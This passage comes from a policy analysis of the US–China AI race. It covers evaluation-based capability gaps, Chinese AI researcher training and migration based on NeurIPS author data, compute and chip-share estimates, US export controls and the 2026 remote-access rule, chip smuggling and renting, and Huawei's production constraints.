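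The choice of test can matter more than any of this. The measured gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months on the developer's chosen tests and eight months on CAISI's.

### Choosing a measure

The gap in months on difficult tests, with some allowance for unreleased models, is the relevant measure of whether the United States has room to slow down. That gap is about seven to nine months, so Sacks's 2026 estimate of six to nine months was reasonable, and his 2025 estimate was probably too low. Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people keep describing China as catching up even though evaluations consistently show it months behind. She is mostly right about the general frontier, but the cyber results show that the gap can narrow in an important area while China remains behind.

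People who defend computer networks need to know how soon anyone can download a model as dangerous as the best closed one. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months is the best available, but it may not hold after a sudden jump in capability. At that rate, an open model as good as Mythos, which dates from April, would have appeared between August and November 2026. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware still described Chinese models as falling short, especially in cybersecurity, so the lag behind the best hacking models may be longer than seven months.

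A business choosing a model has less reason to care which one is most advanced. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build an online coffee shop, and most produced one that worked perfectly. The cost was $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. OpenAI's cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $4.35, so low prices aren't only a Chinese advantage. An American start-up in the same article, Polsia, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost weren't a problem. China could therefore win many customers even while its best models remain half a year behind.

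Patents are useful for studying who is trying to commercialise AI, but nearly useless for judging who has the best model. Highly cited papers are a better guide to a country's research strength, but they are becoming less reliable because the leading companies leave so much of what they know unpublished. Where researchers work has become more important than where they publish, because they carry that unpublished knowledge with them.

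## Chinese research talent and where it works

About half of the researchers who publish at the leading AI conference took their first degree in China. Most of them used to go abroad, usually to the United States, but China now keeps more of its new graduates, and about two-thirds of these researchers work there. Most Chinese researchers who had already settled in America have stayed, so American companies still depend heavily on Chinese talent.

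### Counting authors at one conference

The best figures come from studies of authors at NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, took random samples of the papers accepted in 2019 and 2022 and looked up each author's degrees and employer. Its report, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), treats these authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, because NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions. The Economist applied the same method to the December 2025 conference.

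The table combines their results with figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers sampled | 175 | 186 | 600 |
| Authors sampled | 675 | 867 | Almost 4,000 |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
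| First degree in the United States | 20% | Not given | 12% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, work in China | 37% | 58% | 68% |
| Of those working in the United States, have a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | 35% |

China's share of first degrees has barely grown since 2022. Its share of jobs kept rising because more of its graduates stayed.

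MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of seven percentage points, so the changes since 2019 are too large to be chance. The same formula gives the larger 2025 sample a margin of about four points. China's five-point lead over the United States as a place of work is therefore less certain than those changes.

An author of a NeurIPS paper isn't necessarily a top researcher. A tally of authors gives the sixth of seven the same weight as the first, and author lists have grown from about four names per paper in 2019 to between six and seven in 2025. MacroPolo also studied all 955 people who wrote the papers chosen for oral presentation in 2022, whom it considers roughly the top 2%. Far more of them worked in the United States than in any other country.

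NeurIPS data may also overstate China's position. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little.

People with a Chinese first degree and an American job made up about 16% of all NeurIPS authors in 2019 and about 11% in 2025. But NeurIPS accepted more than three times as many papers in 2025, so their number almost certainly rose, and the falling American share doesn't mean that Chinese researchers have left.

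### Degree, workplace and nationality

About four times as many AI researchers earned their first degree in China as in the United States. The gap is smaller by workplace, with 37% working in China and 32% in the United States, which was comfortably ahead on this measure as recently as 2022. These figures do not show how many of the researchers are Chinese or American nationals.

MacroPolo uses the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. A Chinese citizen who took a first degree at MIT therefore counts as American, while someone who took one at Tsinghua University and later became an American citizen still counts as Chinese. MacroPolo describes 42% of top-tier researchers in 2022 as "foreign nationals" working in another country, but it didn't collect data on their citizenship, only on their degrees.

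Evidence from inside the American companies is patchier. In June 2025, a leaked staff list from Meta's new superintelligence laboratory described half the staff as being from China. The Economist looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one Chinese degree, though the group included marketing, design and leadership staff. Chinese researchers are clearly important to both companies, but the two figures measure different things and can't be combined into a general share.

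China also leads in counts of all AI researchers, not just the best. According to the data firm Digital Science, China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, although 47% of them are students, compared with about 30% in the West. Lynch's statement that the United States has the most AI researchers is probably true only if China is excluded. Stanford HAI took its numbers from the company Zeki, whose data cover 21 countries but not China.

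### Why more graduates stay

China first had to train many more researchers. According to MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*, the number of Chinese authors at NeurIPS rose from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018. Universities also added AI degrees, and MIT Technology Review (2024) puts the number of AI majors at about 2,000. By 2025, nine of the ten universities that had awarded the most first degrees to NeurIPS authors were Chinese. Tsinghua had awarded first degrees to 4% of the authors, compared with 1% for MIT, the leading American university.

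For years this expansion mainly helped the United States. MacroPolo (2019) argued that Beijing had spent most of its money on training researchers and too little on persuading them to stay. China's 2017 AI plan had promised special recruitment channels and competitive pay, but MacroPolo was unsure whether these would reverse the flow of researchers abroad.

Research jobs in China have since become much better. Sheehan and Zhuang write that five or ten years ago researchers had few chances to work at the frontier there. Now Chinese companies train models close to the best American ones, and researchers can join them without moving across the world or working in a second language. Government schemes such as the Qiming Plan offer returning scientists more than 700,000 yuan a year (about $100,000), plus research grants and help with housing. Early-career returnees told The Economist that interesting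 jobs and being near family outweighed long hours and fierce competition.

American policy has pushed in the same direction. From 2018, the first Trump administration restricted some student visas and discussed banning all Chinese students. Students who needed to renew a visa faced long delays and couldn't be sure of finishing their degrees. The government also prosecuted several Chinese researchers in well-publicised cases, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. In 2025, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China.

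It is hard to say how much of the change is due to visas. Pandemic travel restrictions surely helped keep graduates in China between 2019 and 2022, but the share who stayed rose by another ten percentage points after China reopened its borders. Visa policy towards China can't be the whole explanation either, because Indian researchers have also become more likely to stay at home. MacroPolo found that nearly all of them worked abroad in 2019, while a fifth worked in India in 2022. Better jobs at home are probably an important cause in both countries, and American hostility makes staying an easier choice for Chinese graduates.

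### The 89% fall in movement to America

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. For every 100 people who moved in 2017, 55 moved in the year before last and 11 in the last year, so the last year accounts for about half of the total fall.

The 89% is also probably a fall in net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures. Stanford HAI measures mobility that way, and Lynch's summary appears to place the 89% beside the net-flow chart. Net flow can shrink much faster than arrivals. For example, if 300 researchers arrive and 100 leave, the net gain is 200. If 100 later arrive and 78 leave, the net gain is 22, which is 89% lower, even though arrivals have fallen by only two-thirds. Stanford HAI finds that both arrivals and departures have been declining.

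The choice of 2017 hides most of the story. The net gain peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and had fallen to 26.0 by 2025. If the published percentages refer to the same series, the other two values follow from them:

| Year | Net American gain (12-month average) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | About 236 (calculated) |
| 2022 | 324.6 |
| 2024 | About 130 (calculated) |
| 2025 | 26.0 |

The United States' ability to attract researchers was greater in 2022 than in 2017, then dropped rapidly. Part of the latest drop may be an artefact, because people often update their public career records some time after they move.

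The averages appear to be of monthly figures. A net gain of 26 people a month is only about 310 a year, and Zeki counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States. Even at the 2022 peak, the yearly gain was just under 2% of that number. A sudden fall in arrivals would therefore take years to weaken American research seriously. Zeki doesn't cover China, so its data are poor evidence about Chinese researchers.

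### Those already in America

Matt Sheehan, who worked on the original MacroPolo study, and Sophie Zhuang looked up where 100 researchers from MacroPolo's 2019 sample were in 2025. These were all the authors in the sample who had a Chinese first degree and worked or studied at American institutions.

| Position in 2025 | Number of researchers |
|---|---|
| American companies | 41 |
| Professors at American universities | 40 |
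| Doctoral or postdoctoral researchers in the United States | 6 |
| Chinese companies or universities | 10 |
| Institutions in other countries | 3 |

With only 100 people in the sample, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from 79% to 92%. That range includes the historical figure of about 90% for Chinese researchers who came to America for a doctorate. Some of the 87 who stayed may leave later. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) tracks scientists in many fields for up to 15 years after their doctorates, compared with six years for Sheehan and Zhuang.

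The Economist's figures look less reassuring for the United States. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. But the two groups contain different people, and the 2025 group includes recent graduates who never settled abroad. Researchers who join secretive American laboratories may also stop publishing and drop out of the sample, while professors in Beijing stay in it. The 28% is therefore probably a little too high, but newer graduates seem more willing to go home.

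A few returnees can matter a great deal. Of the ten people in the 2019 group who returned to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and set up Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Losing one such person could hurt the United States more than losing dozens of average researchers.

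American companies still have much to attract researchers. Qian estimates that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, so it had far fewer jobs to fill. Researchers in China also have less freedom to try out ideas, because their employers are short of computing power. Qian's conclusion that talent flows only from China to the United States is too strong, given the returnees, but she is right that a handful of famous cases doesn't amount to a general exodus.

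### Who built DeepSeek's models

People often cite DeepSeek as proof that China no longer needs the United States to train its researchers. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China". The Economist claims more narrowly that none of the core contributors to its R1 model held a foreign degree.

The most detailed evidence comes from Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), which traces the careers of the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. About 24% had some tie to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there. Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution adds the V3.2 and V4 papers, bringing the total to 356 researchers.

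Johnston and Zegart found career records for 271 of the 356. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, and 80 had an American affiliation at some point. An affiliation can be a job, an exchange year or a short visit, so these figures don't contradict The Economist's claim about degrees. But they suggest that Brookings' description is too sweeping for the company as a whole. The 31 people who appear on all seven papers may be more international than the rest, since only ten are known to have spent their whole careers in China.

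The 80 authors with American experience are also the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations. Johnston and Zegart see this as a sign that America trains excellent researchers and then loses them. Citations are an imperfect guide, because a few famous papers can raise the average and DeepSeek's papers have attracted many citations since 2025.

Johnston and Zegart also report that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers return in general, because their sample consisted of people who had written papers for a Chinese company, most of whom would be expected to be in China. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and checked who had left, which is a much better test of whether the country keeps its researchers.

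The DeepSeek data are useful evidence of what researchers trained in China can do. More than half of the authors with known careers never had an American affiliation, yet the company built models close to the frontier. A tighter American visa policy would not have stopped these researchers.

### Europe and Japan

Continental Europe trains good researchers and loses many of them. In 2019, 17% of NeurIPS authors had earned their first degree there, but only 10% worked there. Its graduates made up 11% of the authors at American institutions, so more than a third of the researchers it had trained were working in the United States. By 2022, Britain and continental Europe had become slightly more popular places to work.

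The table compares some of the smaller powers with the United States. The NeurIPS numbers come from The Economist's ranking of countries. They add up to more than its 2025 sample, so they probably include earlier conferences, but the proportions are still useful. The other columns give Stanford HAI's figures for 2025.

| Country | NeurIPS authors working there | Leading AI authors and inventors | Net gain (12-month average) |
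|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,810 | 220,520 | +26.0 |
| Britain | 230 | 34,370 | +5.2 |
| Germany | 210 | 48,520 | −2.4 |
| Switzerland | 129 | 9,980 | +0.3 |
| France | 103 | 18,820 | +0.1 |
| Japan | 76 | 6,280 | 0.0 |

In 2025, Britain had a small net gain of AI researchers and Germany had a slight net loss. Switzerland has more leading AI authors and inventors per head than any other country in the data. But Britain, Germany, Switzerland and France together have only 672 of the NeurIPS authors, not much more than a third of the American number.

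Japan's main problem is that it has few leading AI researchers. It neither attracts nor loses many. Zeki puts Japan's total at about an eighth of Germany's, while the NeurIPS count puts it at more than a third. Zeki may undercount Japan's researchers, perhaps because it finds fewer Japanese-language records. Even by the NeurIPS count, Japan has fewer than South Korea (244) and Singapore (157), both much smaller countries. Japan would need many more companies like Sakana AI to change its position.

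### Following and leading

China's supply of researchers helps explain how it follows advances made elsewhere so quickly. A follower already knows that a method works, so it needs people who can understand a published paper, reproduce the result and make it cheaper, and China has thousands of them. DeepSeek's researchers also did original work on R1.

China probably trails the United States for reasons other than a shortage of researchers. More NeurIPS authors work in China than in the United States, yet China's best models are still months behind. To lead, a laboratory needs a lot of computing power to test many ideas that fail, and staff who know what the best laboratories have learned but not published. Most of the people with that knowledge work at American companies, and some of them are Chinese.

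The Economist warns that by 2028 China could have twice as many top researchers as the United States if the trend of the past decade continues. That is possible, but the share of authors with a Chinese first degree has almost stopped growing, and the share of them who stay in China can't rise indefinitely. Even with twice as many top researchers, China might not build the best models if American researchers had many times more chips.

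The data give Americans who want a longer lead good reason to welcome Chinese researchers. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, describes how the United States has long attracted strong foreign students, kept many of them through their most productive years and turned their work into American research and companies. Some take what they learned back to China, but 87 of the 100 in Sheehan and Zhuang's group stayed. Chinese laboratories can also hire graduates who never come to the United States.

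These effects build up over many years. Qian argues that even a real brain drain wouldn't change frontier progress during a planned slowdown. For a slowdown of a year or so, she is very likely right, because training a new researcher takes longer than that and most researchers already in America seem settled.

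## Chips and computing power

The United States is much further ahead of China in chips than in researchers. Estimates of its lead range from about 5:1 to 16:1, mainly because some count the chips in each country, others the chips its companies own, and others the chips its best laboratories can use. American export controls are a major reason the gap stays this wide, although Chinese companies get around them by smuggling chips and by renting them abroad.

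### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Most of these estimates are in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing power of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Epoch AI bases the conversion on each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision calculation that suits AI. The unit ignores memory and software, so it probably makes Chinese chips look a little better than they are.

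Epoch AI's shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China, a ratio of about seven to one, describe where chips have ended up since 2022. Epoch AI tracks chips through customs records and adds those China makes itself. Its earlier count, from May 2025, covered clusters, which are large groups of connected chips. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The customs estimate is probably the better guide because it is newer and doesn't depend on finding each data centre.

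AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that export controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which in 2025 reportedly spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies. Dividing a quarter by 1.6 gives a rough estimate that Chinese companies bought a little under a sixth as much computing power, which is close to Epoch AI's ratio.

The gap is wider when measured by ownership. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Europe 2031 puts China's share at about 5%, based on Epoch AI's ownership data. Those data leave out smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 20 million sold worldwide. Including the smuggled chips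 would raise China's share to about 8%.

Owners often rent out their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, get most of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading American developers could use at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Its own figure for data-centre power |
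| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo and one known campus |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Mostly its two Memphis data centres |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | A guess at how Google divides its chips |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Roughly half of Meta's 2.3 million | A guess at how Meta divides its chips |

These five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calls the numbers tentative, and the one for OpenAI is the most reliable. If Epoch AI is also right that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute, the whole country had around 2 million H100-equivalents, not much more than OpenAI alone.

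Chinese AI developers have much less computing power than American ones. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones. 80,000 Hours applies this ratio to the two countries as a whole, but the ratio is probably too high for the chips located in each country.

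| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Location of new compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Ownership, without smuggled chips | 71% (five companies) | About 5% | 14 to 1 |
| Leading laboratories | Not given | Not given | 16 to 1 |

China's share of chips, whether measured by location or ownership, excludes the chips its companies rent abroad, such as when a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia on an American company's chips. The laboratory ratio is in principle the right measure for comparing who can build the best model, but it is also the hardest to estimate.

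### Europe and Japan

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025. Europe 2031 projects that Europe's AI data centres will reach about 2 gigawatts of power by the end of 2026, roughly what OpenAI alone had a year earlier. If companies and governments build most of what they have announced, Europe would have almost 21 gigawatts in 2031. Its share would still be only slightly above 5%, because everyone else is building too.

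The European Commission wants each of its planned gigafactories to have about 100,000 of the latest AI chips, so five would have about 500,000. According to Epoch AI's cluster data, one planned campus in France would have about as many chips. It is a public-private project that the company Fluidstack plans for 2028. Epoch AI rates the campus at 1.3 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The gigafactories could be used to train a good European model, but they wouldn't give Europe as much computing power as one American company, let alone the United States.

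Japan used to be a leader in public supercomputers. Its Fugaku machine was the world's fastest from 2020 to 2022, but it runs on general-purpose processors, which are poorly suited to training large models. Japan's main public machine for AI, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 of Nvidia's H200 chips. That is three times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, but many research groups share the machine. In Epoch AI's cluster data, Japan, Germany and France all play marginal roles.

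Europe and Japan matter more as suppliers of chipmaking equipment. The American controls on China would be much weaker if the Dutch and Japanese governments didn't cooperate.

### From design to finished chip

An AI chip passes through several companies, usually in several countries. The controls now restrict China at nearly every step.

1. A company designs the chip. Nvidia is the leader, and Google and Amazon also design their own. China has capable designers, above all Huawei, and the controls don't stop them from drawing up a chip. They make it hard to get a good one manufactured.
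2. Lithography machines print the circuits onto silicon with light. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Chinese factories use older machines and print a layer in several passes, which is slower and causes more defects.
3. A foundry, or contract chip factory, makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan, while Huawei depends increasingly on the Chinese foundry SMIC. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre and SMIC's best fits 113 million.
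4. Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the logic die very quickly. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix are major suppliers. American rules have barred sales of HBM to China since December 2024.
5. A packaging company joins the logic dies and memory. A single logic die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two of them with eight stacks of HBM.

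Foundries and packagers must also check their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added procedures for this in January 2025, including a requirement that foundries presume an advanced logic chip falls under export controls unless they can show otherwise. The rule addressed a real problem, since a teardown of Huawei's best 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

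The United States and China both depend on Taiwan for semiconductors. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, although Americans often worry about what would happen to Nvidia if China attacked the island.

### Controls, exceptions and reversals

The October 2022 US export controls set limits on chip performance, and Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just below them. A year later, the Commerce Department tightened the limits to cover chips like the H800 and extended the controls to more countries to stop China from buying chips through third parties. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the changes as closing loopholes. Nvidia then designed another weaker chip, the H20, to meet the new limits.

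In December 2024 the Commerce Department added the memory ban and new limits on chipmaking equipment. It also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign bodies that American companies need a licence to supply, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). A month later, just before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration never enforced it.

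Trump's policy on chip sales to China has changed several times. His administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and let them resume in July. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had to let sales resume to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would also allow sales of the H200. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China.

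These decisions had less effect than either supporters or critics expected. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to company accounts cited in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. After Washington approved the H200 in January 2026, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect China's own chip industry.

The timing of each reversal matters because the world's stock of AI chips is growing fast. It roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the computing power that existed at the end of that year had been added within the year. A year of either open sales or strict enforcement could therefore change China's share considerably.

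### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies can still get American chips in several ways, some of them legal. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, that fall just under the export limits.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Even the low figure would be large relative to the roughly 2 million that China has. Trade records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries' trade statistics often disagree.

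In one case described by 80,000 Hours, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with labels for an invented brand. Their network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, about a twentieth of the Malaysian discrepancy.

Enforcement can reduce chip smuggling. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export AI chips. Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Some of the trade may have moved to other countries, so the overall fall in smuggling was probably smaller.

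Renting is the biggest channel through which Chinese companies get access to top chips. Tencent has a deal to rent them from Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Their suitcases each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending that much data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the trained model.

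The Commerce Department had advised that a company renting out computing power wasn't exporting anything, so the export controls allowed it. The department changed its position in November 2026 with a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

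A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a data centre's operator won't disclose enough about its customers, the supplier must assume it needs a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

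Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their owners start renting them to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The department separately requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to reduce smuggling, with an exception for American companies that report what they send.

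At the usual eight chips per server, the engineers' 300 servers held about 2,400 chips, which would have been well over the threshold. But smaller rentals remain legal and useful. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so 750 chips could repeat the whole training run in about five months. A company could also rent from several data centres, but their capacity would count together if the company linked them to train one model.

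The effect of the new rule depends largely on decisions that officials haven't yet made. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that they will judge licence applications case by case, without saying which factors will count. The rule also exempts chips that run commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by shopping and social media companies. That exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can train a language model.

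The rule may also face a legal challenge. The Commerce Department had earlier asked Congress for a law covering remote access, apparently because it thought existing law wasn't enough, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement within the government, because the department's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling, and it released the rule as Trump left for his summit with Xi in Shenzhen.

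### What Huawei can make

If the United States closed all these channels, China would have to rely on its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on average. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei's total computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's range of estimates.

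Memory is the main reason that Huawei can't make more. Epoch AI worked out its production from the memory it could get.

| Huawei chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half of the chips have no HBM, which limits them to work that needs less data per calculation, such as reading a user's prompt. The stockpile of foreign memory will probably run out in 2026.

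Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing quickly, but Nvidia is improving too. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and Epoch AI expects this to fall to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would therefore make about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and still about 100 times as much in 2028.

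Huawei is more competitive at connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips, about five times as many as Nvidia puts in one of its large systems. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that the extra chips more than make up for each one having only a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell. Huawei can therefore build some very powerful systems, but each one uses more of a scarce supply of chips.

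Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows the limits of this strategy. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI counts a building there as operational when its structure is complete and satellite images show cooling fans turning, then estimates the power and chips inside. Despite this fast growth, the site has just 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Colossus 2 must therefore have more than a million H100-equivalents, which is more computing power than all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would provide.

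### Electricity

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it use less efficient chips. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. OpenAI's data centres needed about 1.1 kilowatts at the end of 2025, although the figures may not cover exactly the same equipment. This is why China has about 11% of the world's AI compute measured by power but only about 5% measured in H100-equivalents.

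Cheap, plentiful electricity can't make up for a lack of chips, because a data centre can't compute without them. Electricity would matter more if American companies had chips they couldn't power, or if China's chip production grew faster than Epoch AI expects.

### Do the controls help Huawei?

Jensen Huang, the Nvidia co-founder who resigned in November 2026, long argued that the controls would backfire. He said that if American companies couldn't sell to China, Huawei "has got China covered", according to ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia’s AI Empire?* On this view, the controls protect Huawei from American competition in China, and it can use the profits to improve its chips until China no longer needs American ones. Nvidia would benefit from selling more chips to China, but the argument could still be right.

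Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Park reports in *The Great Decoupling* that the investment firm Bernstein projects Huawei will have about half of China's AI chip market and Nvidia about 8%. But Huawei can take customers from Nvidia while China still has too few chips and its developers fall further behind in total computing power.

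There is also some evidence that Chinese chips can train large models. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said there is "no need to worry" about American restrictions because his company can connect many weaker chips.

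Chinese developers have behaved as though they are worried about their supply of chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent spent billions of dollars hoarding Nvidia chips, according to TechCentral. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Software is part of the problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programs that run on Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. Developers have also flown suitcases of data to Malaysia, which they wouldn't need to do if they could buy enough good domestic chips.

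In a good reply to Huang, the Institute for Progress argues that Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity, which American sales wouldn't change, and that Beijing will reserve customers for Huawei whatever Washington does. Beijing's response to the H200 supports the second point. China also wanted its own chips before the controls began. Its 2017 plan had already identified the lack of high-end chips as a problem.

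Export controls on finished chips affect Huawei differently from controls on memory and chipmaking machines. Banning sales of Nvidia's chips to China gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while banning sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and lithography machines keeps Huawei from making enough chips to meet that demand. Selling China more chips while still withholding the machines would slow Huawei a little at most, and it would immediately give Chinese developers a lot of computing power. An H200 has the same raw computing power as an H100, so a million of them would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire output in 2026.

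Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. The controls on machines and memory also push China to make its own, and it is spending heavily to do so. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines before 2030. Huawei plans a 2030 release for its first AI chip with stacked layers of logic, which pack in more transistors without those machines. If the most important years for AI come before then, as Amodei and Anthropic expect, the controls very probably do the United States more good than harm. But the United States may regret giving China such a strong reason to build a complete chip industry if the competition lasts for decades.

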